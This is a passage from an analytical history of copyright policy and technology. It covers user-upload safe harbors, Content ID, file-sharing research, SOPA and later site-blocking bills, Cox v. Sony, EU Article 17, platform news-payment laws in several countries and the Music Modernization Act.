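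Rosenblatt and Singer calculate that American law on user-upload sites took eight years to settle, the shortest time for any of the six music technologies they studied. They count the law as settled after the last significant ruling or statute, but the dispute continued, with record companies now objecting to how little YouTube paid for music. Their international trade body, IFPI, said Spotify had paid labels about $20 per user in 2015 and YouTube less than $1. Many YouTube users hardly listen to music, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But a label that refused a license still had to seek the removal of each upload, which surely weakened its bargaining position. The European Union later changed its law in response to the record companies' argument.

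The Copyright Office took a similar view in *Section 512 of Title 17*, its May 2020 report on the safe harbors. After a study that began in 2015 and drew more than 92,000 written comments, it concluded that courts had tilted the balance Congress set "askew," in favor of online services. For example, it said courts had read the knowledge standard too narrowly. It recommended that Congress clarify several provisions but did not recommend requiring services to filter uploads, which it said needed more study.

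There was also evidence of an imbalance that hurt users. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by the legal scholar Jennifer Urban and two colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from a set of more than 108 million. Nearly a third were of questionable validity, and about 4 percent targeted material that did not match the work in the complaint. Most of the requests were automated and sent to Google's search engine, so the error rate may not hold for other services. Congress has not acted on the Office's report.

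### Content ID

In October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued, YouTube introduced a system for large rights owners that the law did not require, now called Content ID. A rights owner supplies a reference copy of a song or film, and software compares every upload with it. When the software finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or collect advertising revenue from it. YouTube had paid rights owners about $12 billion through the system by the end of 2024.

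The bargain gave copyright owners automatic detection, which Congress had not provided, and let YouTube keep popular videos that a takedown notice would have removed. Users who borrowed a few seconds of a song did less well, because software cannot judge fair use. YouTube reported 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or half of one percent, and won 60 percent of those disputes, more than 2 million in all. Nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were wrong, because many people do not bother to object or are afraid to.

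Most independent musicians and filmmakers cannot use Content ID directly, because YouTube reserves it for copyright owners that have large catalogues and have shown they need it. The others have to go through a distributor or use simpler tools.

Filtering was still voluntary in the United States, but rights owners could now point to YouTube as proof that it was possible. Smaller platforms found that expectation much harder to meet than a large incumbent did. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. *The Limits of Filtering* (2017), which Evan Engstrom and Nick Feamster wrote for the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that a medium-sized company paid $10,000 to $25,000 a month, or up to $300,000 a year, to license the leading commercial alternative, before any staff costs.

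Even winning in court could be too expensive. Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube, took down infringing videos and used filters, but Universal Music still sued both Veoh and its investors. Veoh won under the safe harbor and an appeals court upheld the ruling, but by then the company had gone bankrupt.

### Whether file sharing reduced music sales

American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, according to the RIAA. File sharing was an obvious possible cause, but two other changes may also have reduced sales. From 2003 Apple sold single songs for 99 cents to people who might once have paid $15 for an album, and fans had mostly finished replacing their vinyl records with compact discs.

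The best-known study to dispute large losses is *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007), by the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf. They matched records of actual downloads over 17 weeks in 2002 with the weekly American sales of 680 albums. Because hit albums are both downloaded and bought more than flops, the economists used German school holidays to isolate the effect of downloading on sales. German teenagers on holiday spent more time sharing files online, which made downloading easier for Americans but had no obvious effect on American record shops. The estimated effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero, and the most pessimistic estimate was a loss of 0.7 percent of industry sales.

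Stan Liebowitz, the economist who had studied radio's effect on records, criticized this result for years. German users supplied only a small part of what Americans downloaded, so their holidays might have made very little difference to American downloading. The researchers also did not release their download data, so others could not check it. Comparing albums with one another also cannot easily show whether file sharing makes people buy less music overall.

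*Piracy on the High C's* (2006), a survey of college students by Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel, found that each album downloaded reduced purchases by about a fifth of an album, though possibly by much more. Downloading cut the students' average spending on hit albums from $126 to $100, while giving them about $70 worth of benefit each. The students gained more than the industry lost because they mostly downloaded music they would not have bought at full price. College students were unusually heavy downloaders, so these numbers do not apply to the whole population.

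Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang reported in a 2014 review, *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, that most published studies, like Rob and Waldfogel's, found that file sharing reduced sales. Their research center had received money from the film studios' association, but their description of the literature seems right. File sharing very probably lost the record companies a substantial number of sales, but far fewer than one per download.

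Lost revenue matters to the public mainly if it leads to less or worse music. Waldfogel (2012) used critics' retrospective lists of the best albums to track quality over several decades and found no decline after Napster, despite predictions of a collapse. Recording and distributing music became much cheaper over the same years, which may have offset the lost income. Many musicians still earned less, so the finding does not show that file sharing was harmless to them.

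### Whether copyright rulings reduced investment

Technology companies described a harm that is even harder to measure, the loss of businesses that nobody started. Michael Carrier, a law professor, interviewed 31 company founders, executives and investors for *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). Many said that the Napster ruling had scared investors away from digital music for years. Investors had reason to worry, because record companies sued Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had backed Napster. Other interviewees described licensing talks in which the labels demanded large advances and shares in the company.

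The interviews are good evidence of how the lawsuits worked but weak evidence of how much innovation they prevented. Founders tend to blame others when their companies fail, and the interviews had no comparison group. The dot-com crash also began in 2000, between the filing of the Napster case and the appeals court's ruling, so investors would have become more cautious anyway.

In 2008, an appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could let customers record television on the company's computers instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customer made the recordings and that playing one back to that customer was not a public performance. The ruling made storing other people's files online legally safer. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), the Harvard economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital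 investment in American and European cloud computing before and after the ruling. He estimated that it led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment in American companies over two and a half years.

The study is more structured than a set of interviews, but in effect it compares two regions before and after a single event. Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006, so American companies may have pulled ahead for reasons unrelated to copyright. The financial crisis also arrived weeks after the ruling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Google, commissioned the study. The ruling plausibly helped American companies, but the study's dollar figures deserve little weight.

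### SOPA and PIPA

By 2010 the studios' main complaint was about foreign websites, which American courts could not easily reach. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act, or PIPA, in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act, or SOPA, in October. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, PIPA would have let the Attorney General get a court order against a foreign site and serve it on American companies. Operators of domain name servers, which turn a web address into a computer's numerical address, would have had to stop directing people to the site. Search engines, advertisers and payment companies would have had to stop dealing with the site too. Rights owners could also have sued, and could have targeted American as well as foreign sites.

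SOPA was broader. As introduced, it let a rights owner send a notice to a payment company or advertising network, which would have five days to stop dealing with a site unless the site objected. No judge had to approve the notice. A general-purpose platform could reasonably fear that one accusation would cut off its income.

Supporters of the bills included film studios, record labels, publishers, the US Chamber of Commerce, the main trade union federation and drug companies worried about counterfeits. Google, Facebook, eBay and other internet companies opposed them, as did civil liberties groups and many network engineers. At the House committee's hearing in November 2011, Google was the only opponent among the six witnesses.

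The problem the supporters described was real, but some of their numbers were poorly sourced. The Senate committee's report on PIPA cited a 2002 customs service press release that put business losses from counterfeiting at $200 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office had reported in 2010 that it could not trace that figure to any data, and that customs no longer used it.

Nobody knows exactly what each side spent lobbying on SOPA, because lobbying reports do not break spending down by bill. The Chamber of Commerce spent about $66 million on lobbying in 2011, including on taxes and health care. Google spent about $9.7 million that year and another $5 million in the first three months of 2012. The research group MapLight found that SOPA's sponsors had received about $2 million in campaign contributions from the film, music and television industries, nearly four times the roughly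 $525,000 they had received from software and internet companies.

Opposition grew online over several months. In November 2011 Tumblr, a blogging site, helped its users place more than 87,000 calls to Congress. In December customers left GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, until it dropped its support for SOPA. In mid-January both sponsors offered to remove domain-name blocking, and the White House criticized that part of the bills. On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia closed for a day, and tens of thousands of other sites joined the protest. Google blacked out its logo and collected about 7 million signatures. ProPublica, a news organization that tracked members' positions, counted 31 opponents in Congress before the blackout and about 100 the day after, including several of PIPA's sponsors. On January 20 the Senate postponed its vote and Smith shelved SOPA.

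Many people in Washington concluded that Google had organized the campaign against SOPA and PIPA, according to Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013). In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) tested this by collecting 9,757 online stories about the bills from September 2010 to January 2012 and mapping the links between them. They found that small technology news sites, campaign groups and individuals did most of the early reporting and organizing, and that traditional media amplified their work later.

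A map of links is good evidence of who led the public debate, but it does not show private meetings with senators or how many people would have called Congress without a message from Google or Wikipedia. Activists probably built the opposition, and large websites then made it enormous. Olson's theory would not have predicted that millions of users would organize against a bill that affected each of them only slightly. But protesting through the websites took almost no effort, and the sites' owners had a commercial interest in spreading the message. The protesters also needed only to block a bill, as broadcasters had with the record royalty.

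### Cox v. Sony

The music companies next sued broadband providers. Cox Communications received more than 160,000 notices about infringing customers in the period covered by the lawsuit. It disconnected 32 customers for infringement, compared with more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In 2019, a jury found Cox liable for infringing more than 10,000 works and awarded nearly $100,000 for each. According to Justia's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), an appeals court then rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited from the infringement. The court upheld contributory liability and ordered a new trial on damages.

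The Supreme Court heard the case on December 1, 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists separate briefs from Google, X, civil liberties groups and the Computer & Communications Industry Association on one side, and from film studios, publishers, songwriters' organizations and authors on the other. A lawyer for the federal government argued in support of Cox.

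Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices in March 2026, reasoned that contributory liability requires intent, and that knowledge of infringement alone cannot prove it. He concluded that Cox had not encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, since internet access has many lawful uses. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* notes that Cox prohibited infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended some accounts.

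The labels also argued that Congress's safe harbor for providers that disconnect repeat infringers would make little sense if providers faced no liability for keeping them as customers. The majority was not persuaded, and the Act does say that failing to qualify for a safe harbor must not count against a provider's other defenses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the labels had not proved Cox's intent. But she thought the majority had restricted liability "in a manner inconsistent with both precedent and statute," as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports, and she would have left room for other forms of secondary liability.

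Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the result but concede that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". Cotropia had filed a brief in the case. Their defense seems right about households, since disconnecting an account punishes everyone who shares it. The labels' complaint about the 1998 bargain is also strong, because a broadband provider now has little need for the safe harbor and so less reason to act on any notice. The ruling did not change the law on vicarious liability, and the Court had earlier declined to hear the labels' own appeal on that point.

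### The site-blocking bills of 2025 and 2026

After SOPA, the studios obtained site-blocking laws or court orders in dozens of other countries. American courts occasionally ordered blocking too. The 1998 Act mentions orders requiring a carrier to block a specific foreign site, but a court probably needs grounds for holding the carrier liable before it can issue one, and *Cox* made such grounds harder to find.

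Representative Zoe Lofgren, once one of SOPA's leading opponents, introduced a new site-blocking bill in January 2025. Four senators followed that July with the Block BEARD Act. According to TorrentFreak, a news site about piracy, the Senate bill came out of years of private talks, in which broadband companies seem to have taken part. The two efforts merged into the DEFEND IP Act of September 24, 2026, a step the payments news site PYMNTS attributes to the *Cox* ruling. Two of the act's Senate sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff, were original sponsors of SOPA. Less than two weeks before the DEFEND IP Act, Representative Darrell Issa, who chairs the House subcommittee on copyright, had introduced a rival bill, the American Copyright Protection Act.

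According to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), earlier bills failed because they lacked due process, threatened free speech and granted overly broad powers. The table draws on Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, which compares the two new bills. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer, often abroad.

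| | SOPA as introduced (2011) | Issa's bill (2026) | DEFEND IP Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Foreign and American | Foreign only | Foreign only |
| Search engines, payment companies and advertisers | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Broadband providers | Covered | Those with at least 100,000 users | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers |
| Domain name services | Covered | Those with at least 100,000 users | Public ones with over $100 million in revenue |
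| VPNs | Not named | Those with at least 100,000 users | Exempt if they offer only a VPN |
| Court order | Not needed to cut off payments and advertising | Always needed | Always needed |

Under both new bills, a rights owner must persuade a federal court that a site is a piracy site before asking for a blocking order. The DEFEND IP Act gives the site's operator 20 days to respond, but the judge can proceed without a response. An order lasts a year and can be renewed. According to Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, the provider chooses the blocking method and is immune if it complies in good faith. Issa's bill goes further by shielding providers from copyright damages. Unlike the DEFEND IP Act, it also offers up to $250,000 to a site blocked through a rights owner's error.

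With these changes, the proposals no longer target many of the companies that fought SOPA. Google would not have to alter its search results, though its domain name service would be covered. Even R Street's *ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy*, a critique from a free-market think tank, calls the 2025 proposals far narrower than SOPA. The Motion Picture Association, the RIAA and the actors' and directors' unions support the DEFEND IP Act.

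Madigan (2026) argues for site blocking in *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking* on the grounds that nothing else reaches anonymous operators overseas. At a House hearing in June 2026, a lawyer for Amblin Entertainment said that traffic to targeted sites had fallen by 70 percent in Portugal (IPWatchdog, *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES*, 2026). That drop is weak evidence of higher sales, because people may have switched to other pirate sites.

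In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher and several colleagues tested whether blocking pirate sites in Britain increased the use of legal services. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. When courts blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and VPNs, and their use of legal services did not rise. When courts blocked 53 sites in 2014, use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 percent among the people affected. Blocking can therefore increase legal viewing if it covers many sites at once, but blocking more sites also creates more opportunities for mistakes.

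Opponents worry most about those mistakes. The EFF warns that unrelated websites often share a numerical address, so blocking one can block them all. In October 2024, Italy's blocking system briefly cut off part of Google Drive. The American bills should be safer than Italy's system, which blocks sites within 30 minutes and without a judge, but both bills let rights owners seek orders before a live sports event begins. The advocacy group Public Knowledge adds that an order to a global domain name service could block a site for users in other countries. Issa's decision to cover VPNs drew new objections because businesses use them for security.

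The Senate version of the DEFEND IP Act went to the Judiciary Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Other members would have to reintroduce the bills, because Issa is retiring and Senator Thom Tillis, who leads the DEFEND IP Act in the Senate, did not seek reelection.

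## Laws that make platforms license or pay, 2013–2026

From about 2013, music companies and news publishers focused much of their lobbying on laws that would make large platforms such as YouTube, Google Search and Facebook buy licenses or pay in some other way. They sought payment instead of site blocking, which is for websites that nobody expects to pay, because these platforms had plenty of money and most rights owners wanted to stay on them.

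### The value gap and Article 17

IFPI used the term "value gap" for the difference between what Spotify and YouTube paid for music. Rosenblatt and Singer attribute the gap to the fact that Spotify can play a recording only after its owner agrees to terms, while YouTube can play whatever users upload until the owner objects. Labels feared that YouTube's low rates also pulled down what Spotify would pay.

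In September 2016 the European Commission proposed a copyright directive that would make upload platforms work with rights owners to keep unlicensed works off their services. The proposal named content recognition technology as one way to do this. Record labels, music publishers and collecting societies supported the proposal. Google, civil liberties groups, Wikipedia's volunteers and many YouTube performers opposed it, and about five million people signed a petition against it.

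The European Parliament sent its committee's version of the copyright directive back for changes in July 2018 and approved an amended one in September. By then rights owners had split, and film producers and football leagues asked to be left out of the new rules. They mostly wanted to block uploads, not license them, and thought existing case law served them better. In March 2019 tens of thousands of people marched in German cities against "upload filters". Three days later Parliament passed the directive by 348 votes to 274. A motion to allow votes on individual amendments had just failed by five votes. It would have passed if the members who later said they had pressed the wrong button had voted as they intended.

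The protesters lost the vote, but they had changed the text. The final version, Article 17, does not mention recognition technology, and it rules out any general duty to monitor. Users may quote, criticize and parody, and can have a person review a blocked upload. Nonprofit encyclopedias, scientific archives, open-source software sites and online marketplaces are exempt. These exemptions match the groups that lobbied, but they also make sense, since encyclopedias, for example, are rarely used to hear pirated songs.

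The main change, according to a European Commission staff paper, is that a platform that gives the public access to users' uploads now performs a copyright act itself, so it needs permission. Without permission, it is liable unless it made its "best efforts" to get a license and to keep out works that owners had identified, promptly removed infringing copies, and tried to stop them from returning. Services less than three years old with annual revenue under €10 million need only seek licenses and respond to notices, until they pass five million monthly visitors. A service loses this lighter treatment after three years, however small it is, although courts must take its size into account.

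In April 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld the filtering duty, which Poland had challenged as a violation of free expression. The judges accepted that large platforms could not comply without automatic filters, as protesters had said and the directive's supporters had often denied. But they also held that a filter would be illegal if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and that platforms need not block material if they would have to assess its legality themselves.

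No filter can reliably recognize a parody, so the ruling's effect depends on national law. Germany's law presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of film or sound, if the user combines them with other material and takes less than half of the work. These extracts generally stay online while the platform considers a complaint. Germany also gave authors and performers a claim to payment directly from the platform, so that the money would not all go to labels.

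There is little evidence on whether Article 17 raised royalties. Rosenblatt and Singer report that its main result was higher rates in agreements with YouTube and similar services, but their source is the music publishers' international trade body, which had lobbied for the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a blog post on the law's first five years, notes that neither platforms nor rights owners had published figures, and infers that the gain for authors and performers was "limited at best." YouTube says its annual payments to the music industry rose from $4 billion to $8 billion between 2021 and 2025, but those totals are worldwide and include its paid subscriptions, so they provide almost no evidence of Article 17's effect.

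The law did not bring the "end of the internet" that some opponents had predicted, a phrase recalled in the Copyright Society's *Article 17* (2025). Its effect on small platforms is harder to judge, because nobody can count the ones that never launched. The Commission began reviewing the whole directive in May 2026, according to Mann's *EC consults on copyright update* (2026). Book authors were already angry. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026), they thanked governments "for nothing" and complained that national laws had left them no means of enforcement.

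### Germany, Spain and the value of a link

News publishers had a weaker legal claim than record labels because Google News showed only a headline, a line or two of text and a link, which copyright usually allows. Publishers argued that many people read the extract and never clicked, while Google took the advertising money that had once paid for reporting. Google replied that it sent publishers readers for free, and that any publisher could keep its pages out of the search engine with a line of code, though very few did.

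Germany gave press publishers a new one-year right over extracts in 2013, but exempted "very small" extracts without defining the term. Google asked publishers to let it use their extracts for free. Axel Springer, the country's largest newspaper publisher, refused for several of its titles, and in October 2014 Google cut those listings to headlines only. Springer reported that visits from Google's search results fell by 40 percent and visits from Google News by 80 percent. After about two weeks, Springer agreed to let Google use the extracts for free. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that the law was unenforceable because Germany had failed to notify the European Commission before passing it.

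Spain's daily newspapers thought a fee that publishers could not waive would solve this problem, because Google could not then play publishers off against one another. The law imposing that fee took effect in January 2015, but Google had closed Google News in Spain in December 2014, before it owed anything.

Google News's closure in Spain let economists measure how the aggregator affected news reading. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared Spaniards who had used Google News with similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users read about 20 percent less news, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by about 10 percent. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large ones saw no significant change. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil estimated that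 daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 percent, and found that smaller sites lost more.

These results are consistent with publishers' positions on the law. The association of daily newspapers had lobbied for the fee, and an association of smaller publishers had opposed it. Readers who no longer saw a mixture of sources on Google News went directly to newspapers they already knew, so the law, even though it failed, may have hurt the big newspapers less than their rivals. Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after the government let publishers negotiate individually.

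Article 15 of the 2019 directive extended the press publishers' right to the whole EU. The right lasts two years, does not cover links or "very short extracts", and entitles journalists to a share of the money. France adopted it first, and Google again offered to show extracts only from publishers that charged nothing. This time the French competition authority intervened. In 2020 it ordered Google to negotiate, and it fined the company €500 million in 2021 for not doing so in good faith and another €250 million in 2024 for breaking later promises. Google signed deals with hundreds of French publications. Since the right was much like Germany's, the regulator's intervention almost certainly explains the different outcome.

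### Australia makes it expensive to refuse

Australia used competition law rather than copyright from the start. Under its 2021 News Media Bargaining Code, the government could designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with news companies. If they could not agree, an arbitrator would choose one of the two sides' final offers, a method that discourages extreme demands.

Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, and also took down the pages of health departments and charities. It restored them after the government amended the bill. iTnews' *Australia's landmark media code clears parliament* describes the changes as favoring the technology companies. The most important change required the government to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Google and Facebook signed enough deals to avoid designation, and the government never designated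 any platform. The deals were worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to Bucy (2026), but they were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the money went to journalism.

In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals. Designating Meta would have been pointless if it then stopped carrying news. Parliament therefore passed the News Bargaining Incentive in August 2026, which applies whether or not a platform carries news. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out the terms. A company with a large search or social media service and more than A$250 million in relevant Australian advertising revenue owes 2.75 percent of that revenue. It can reduce the charge by paying news publishers, with each dollar counting as $1.50, or $2 if it goes to a small or medium-sized business. The company needs deals with at least eight publishers, and none can account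 for more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$2 billion in advertising revenue would owe a charge of A$55 million. It could cancel the charge by paying large publishers about A$37 million, so making deals would be cheaper than refusing.

The government had cut the limit per publisher to 17 percent the week before it introduced the bill. News Corp and Nine, two of the country's largest media companies, objected that this undervalued the businesses that employed the most journalists, and the government restored the limit to 25 percent, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). At least six publishers would have had to share the money that cancels a platform's charge under the lower limit, but at 25 percent four large ones can take nearly all of it, with much smaller deals for the other four.

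Any charge a platform pays goes into a fund for journalism. Ten percent of the fund goes to the national news agency and very small publishers (UTS, 2026). News companies share the rest according to how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-audience outlets. This is a better rule than letting Google choose which outlets get paid. But companies that already have deals with platforms can also draw on the fund, and Parliament rejected amendments that would have given small publishers more. UTS, a Sydney university with a center for media research, concludes that the larger companies seem to gain under every likely outcome.

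Meta calls the charge a discriminatory tax. It argues that publishers post on Facebook voluntarily because they profit from the readers, and that the levy has "no credible connection to news" (AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026)). This objection is strong if the levy is meant to pay for copying, because a company that carries no news uses nobody's work but still owes the money. The law is easier to defend as a tax on advertising that supports journalism, but then it is odd to let the taxed companies decide which newspapers to support.

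NetChoice, an American technology trade group, wants the US government to open a Section 301 investigation into the Australian law. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs on a country whose practices burden American commerce. Maguire (2026) reported in *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe* that an Australian minister said the law would survive one.

### Canada and the news ban

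Canada copied the 2021 Australian code in its Online News Act of June 2023, which required Google and Meta to bargain over news they made available, including by linking to it. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in August and, unlike in Australia, kept the block in place. Google threatened to do the same, then negotiated a five-year exemption from compulsory bargaining in return for C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Officials had expected about C$172 million a year.

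Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026) reports that the first year's money, more than C$96 million, went to 459 news businesses, an average of about C$209,000 each. A second payment of C$102 million followed in January 2026. An independent collective with published criteria distributes this money, unlike the money from the Australian deals. Kint (2026), who heads a publishers' trade association, cites the payments as proof that the law works.

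The money has to be weighed against the audience the outlets lost. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* found that a year after Meta's news ban began, Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and 43 percent across all social media. About 30 percent of the local outlets previously active on social media had become inactive. The ban does not seem to have hurt Meta. A study of 987 outlets, described in Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (2024), found no drop in engagement among Meta's users, some of whom posted screenshots of articles instead of links.

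Engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares, is a poor measure of a newspaper's income. Before the ban, Meta claimed that it sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks a year, worth C$230 million. Meta had reason to exaggerate, but even half that amount would be more than Google pays. Large newspapers with loyal subscribers probably gained from the law, but a local site that got most of its readers from Facebook may well have been better off without it.

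The Canadian government's commitment to the Act now looks doubtful. The United States has named the Act as a trade irritant. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Politico reported that Meta had nearly won an exemption before trade talks collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian journalists, urged the government in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) to reject any deal worth less than Google's. Geist (2026), a law professor and longtime critic of the Act, argues that the government effectively gave up on making platforms pay by putting about $1.5 billion of taxpayers' money into culture and news in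 its November budget.

Technology is also undermining the law. Google increasingly answers searches with AI-written text, so a right to payment for links matters less. howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, expects Google to argue this when its agreement expires in 2029. Australia's new law has the same weakness because it excludes AI services that answer questions without searching the web.

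### The Music Modernization Act

The American music industry also had a payment problem, but Congress solved most of it in 2018 with a bill that drew no recorded votes against it. Spotify needed a license for each song as well as for each recording. The compulsory license of 1909 covered the songs, but a service had to file a separate notice for each composition, and by the late 2010s labels were delivering tens of thousands of tracks a day. Rosenblatt and Singer explain that the labels usually did not identify the songwriters. Many songwriters therefore went unpaid, and the services risked huge statutory damages. Wixen, a music publisher, sued Spotify for $1.6 billion in the last days of 2017.

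A similar reform had failed in 2006, when streaming earned too little for anyone to compromise. This time the music publishers' association and the streaming services' association together wrote the central provisions of the Music Modernization Act. The act created a blanket license that covers every song. A new nonprofit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, matches recordings to songs and pays the owners. Publishers and songwriters run it, and the streaming services cover its costs. In exchange, the act limited what services could owe in suits filed after 2017, which left Wixen's earlier suit unaffected. A service that had tried in good faith to find the owners, and handed over the royalties it still held, would owe only those royalties.

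The Act also gave producers a way to collect royalties directly and made digital services pay for recordings from before 1972, which federal copyright had not covered. SiriusXM, the satellite radio company, dropped its opposition after the bill's sponsors let it keep its existing royalty rate through 2027. Libraries and public-interest groups won an end date for the old recordings' protection, and those made before 1923 entered the public domain in 2022. The Act is one of the few industry bargains that would have passed Kastenmeier's test of adding something to the public domain.

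Music differed from news mostly because a music service cannot drop music, while Meta could drop news and lose little. Spotify already owed the money, so it gained from a cheaper way to pay and from protection against lawsuits. The Act also avoided the hardest question in the news laws, which was whether a platform should have to pay at all.

In early 2021 the services paid the new collective $424 million in royalties that they could not match with owners. If nobody claims such money, the Act lets the collective divide it among known publishers according to their market share, so the largest publishers gain when the collective fails to find an obscure songwriter. Eminem's publisher, which had sued Spotify in 2019, argued that the limit on past liability was unconstitutional, but it lost in 2024 on other grounds.

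The biggest dispute since then has been over how much Spotify pays. Spotify added audiobooks to its main American subscription in November 2023, and in March 2024 it began reporting the subscription as a "bundle", which carries a lower royalty for songs. Billboard estimated that this would cost songwriters and publishers about $150 million in the first year. The collective sued. A judge dismissed the case in January 2025 but later allowed a new complaint. The definition of a bundle came from a rate settlement that the publishers' association had negotiated with the streaming services in 2022.

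## What the record suggested when generative AI arrived

The chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made generative AI familiar to the public. Rights owners and AI companies then both began citing earlier copyright fights as precedents.

In one of those precedents, a technology company, rather than its customers, did the copying. In 2004 Google began scanning millions of library books to build a search engine that showed short snippets of text. Authors and publishers sued. *Generative AI* (Samuelson 2025) describes the settlement they then proposed with Google, which would have let Google sell access to the books, except those whose owners opted out, and sent 63 percent of the revenue to a registry for rights owners. A judge rejected the deal in 2011, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the scanning was fair use.

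The table compares the main fights as they stood in November 2022. Some entries are judgments, especially those on who gained.

| Technology | Who asked for a change | Who opposed it | Who decided | Resulting rule | Who gained most | Still law? | Governs later technology? | Fight over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls and records | Composers, music publishers, Aeolian | Rival manufacturers | Congress, 1909 | Compulsory license | Publishers, Aeolian's rivals | Yes | Yes | No |
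| Songs on radio | Broadcasters seeking an exemption | Songwriters, publishers | Courts, antitrust settlements | Stations pay fees that a court can set | Both sides | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recordings on radio | Record companies, performers | Broadcasters | Congress, 1971 and 1976 | Stations pay nothing | Broadcasters | Yes | No, digital radio pays | No |
| Cable television | Film studios | Cable operators | Congress, 1976 | Compulsory license | Both sides | Yes | No | Mostly |
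| Photocopying | Journal publishers | Libraries, teachers | Courts, Congress | Some free copying, licenses for companies | Libraries, later publishers | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Video recorders | Film studios | Electronics makers, owners of recorders | Supreme Court, 1984 | Sale is legal if the machine has substantial lawful uses | Electronics makers, viewers, later studios | Yes | Yes, more narrowly | Only for the machines |
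| Digital audio recorders | Record companies, songwriters | Electronics makers | Congress, 1992 | Levy and copying limits | Computer makers, through an exemption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digital locks | Studios, labels | Electronics makers, libraries, researchers | Congress, 1998 | Ban on breaking locks | Studios, labels, device makers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online hosting | Internet and telephone companies | Studios, labels | Congress, 1998 | Safe harbors | Platforms | Yes | Yes | No |
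| File sharing | Labels, studios | File-sharing companies | Courts, 2001 and 2005 | Liability for promoting infringement | Labels, licensed services | Yes | Yes | No |
| Book scanning | Authors, publishers | Google, university libraries | Courts, 2014 and 2015 | Scanning for search is fair use | Google, libraries, readers | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| Foreign pirate sites | Studios, labels, publishers | Internet companies, millions of users | Congress, 2012 | None | Internet companies | – | – | No |
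| Songs on streaming services | Publishers and services together | Few | Congress, 2018 | Blanket compulsory license | Both sides | Yes | Too early | No |
| User uploads in Europe | Labels, publishers | Platforms, user groups | European Union, 2019 | License uploads or try to block them | Probably large rights owners | Yes | Too early | No |
| News extracts | News publishers | Google, Facebook, some small publishers | Legislatures, competition authorities | Duty to pay or bargain in some countries | Large publishers | Partly | Too early | No |

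Nearly every rule that passed was still law, so remaining in force is a weak test of a rule's durability. But only the fight over digital audio recorders had clearly ended, and hardly anybody used those any more.

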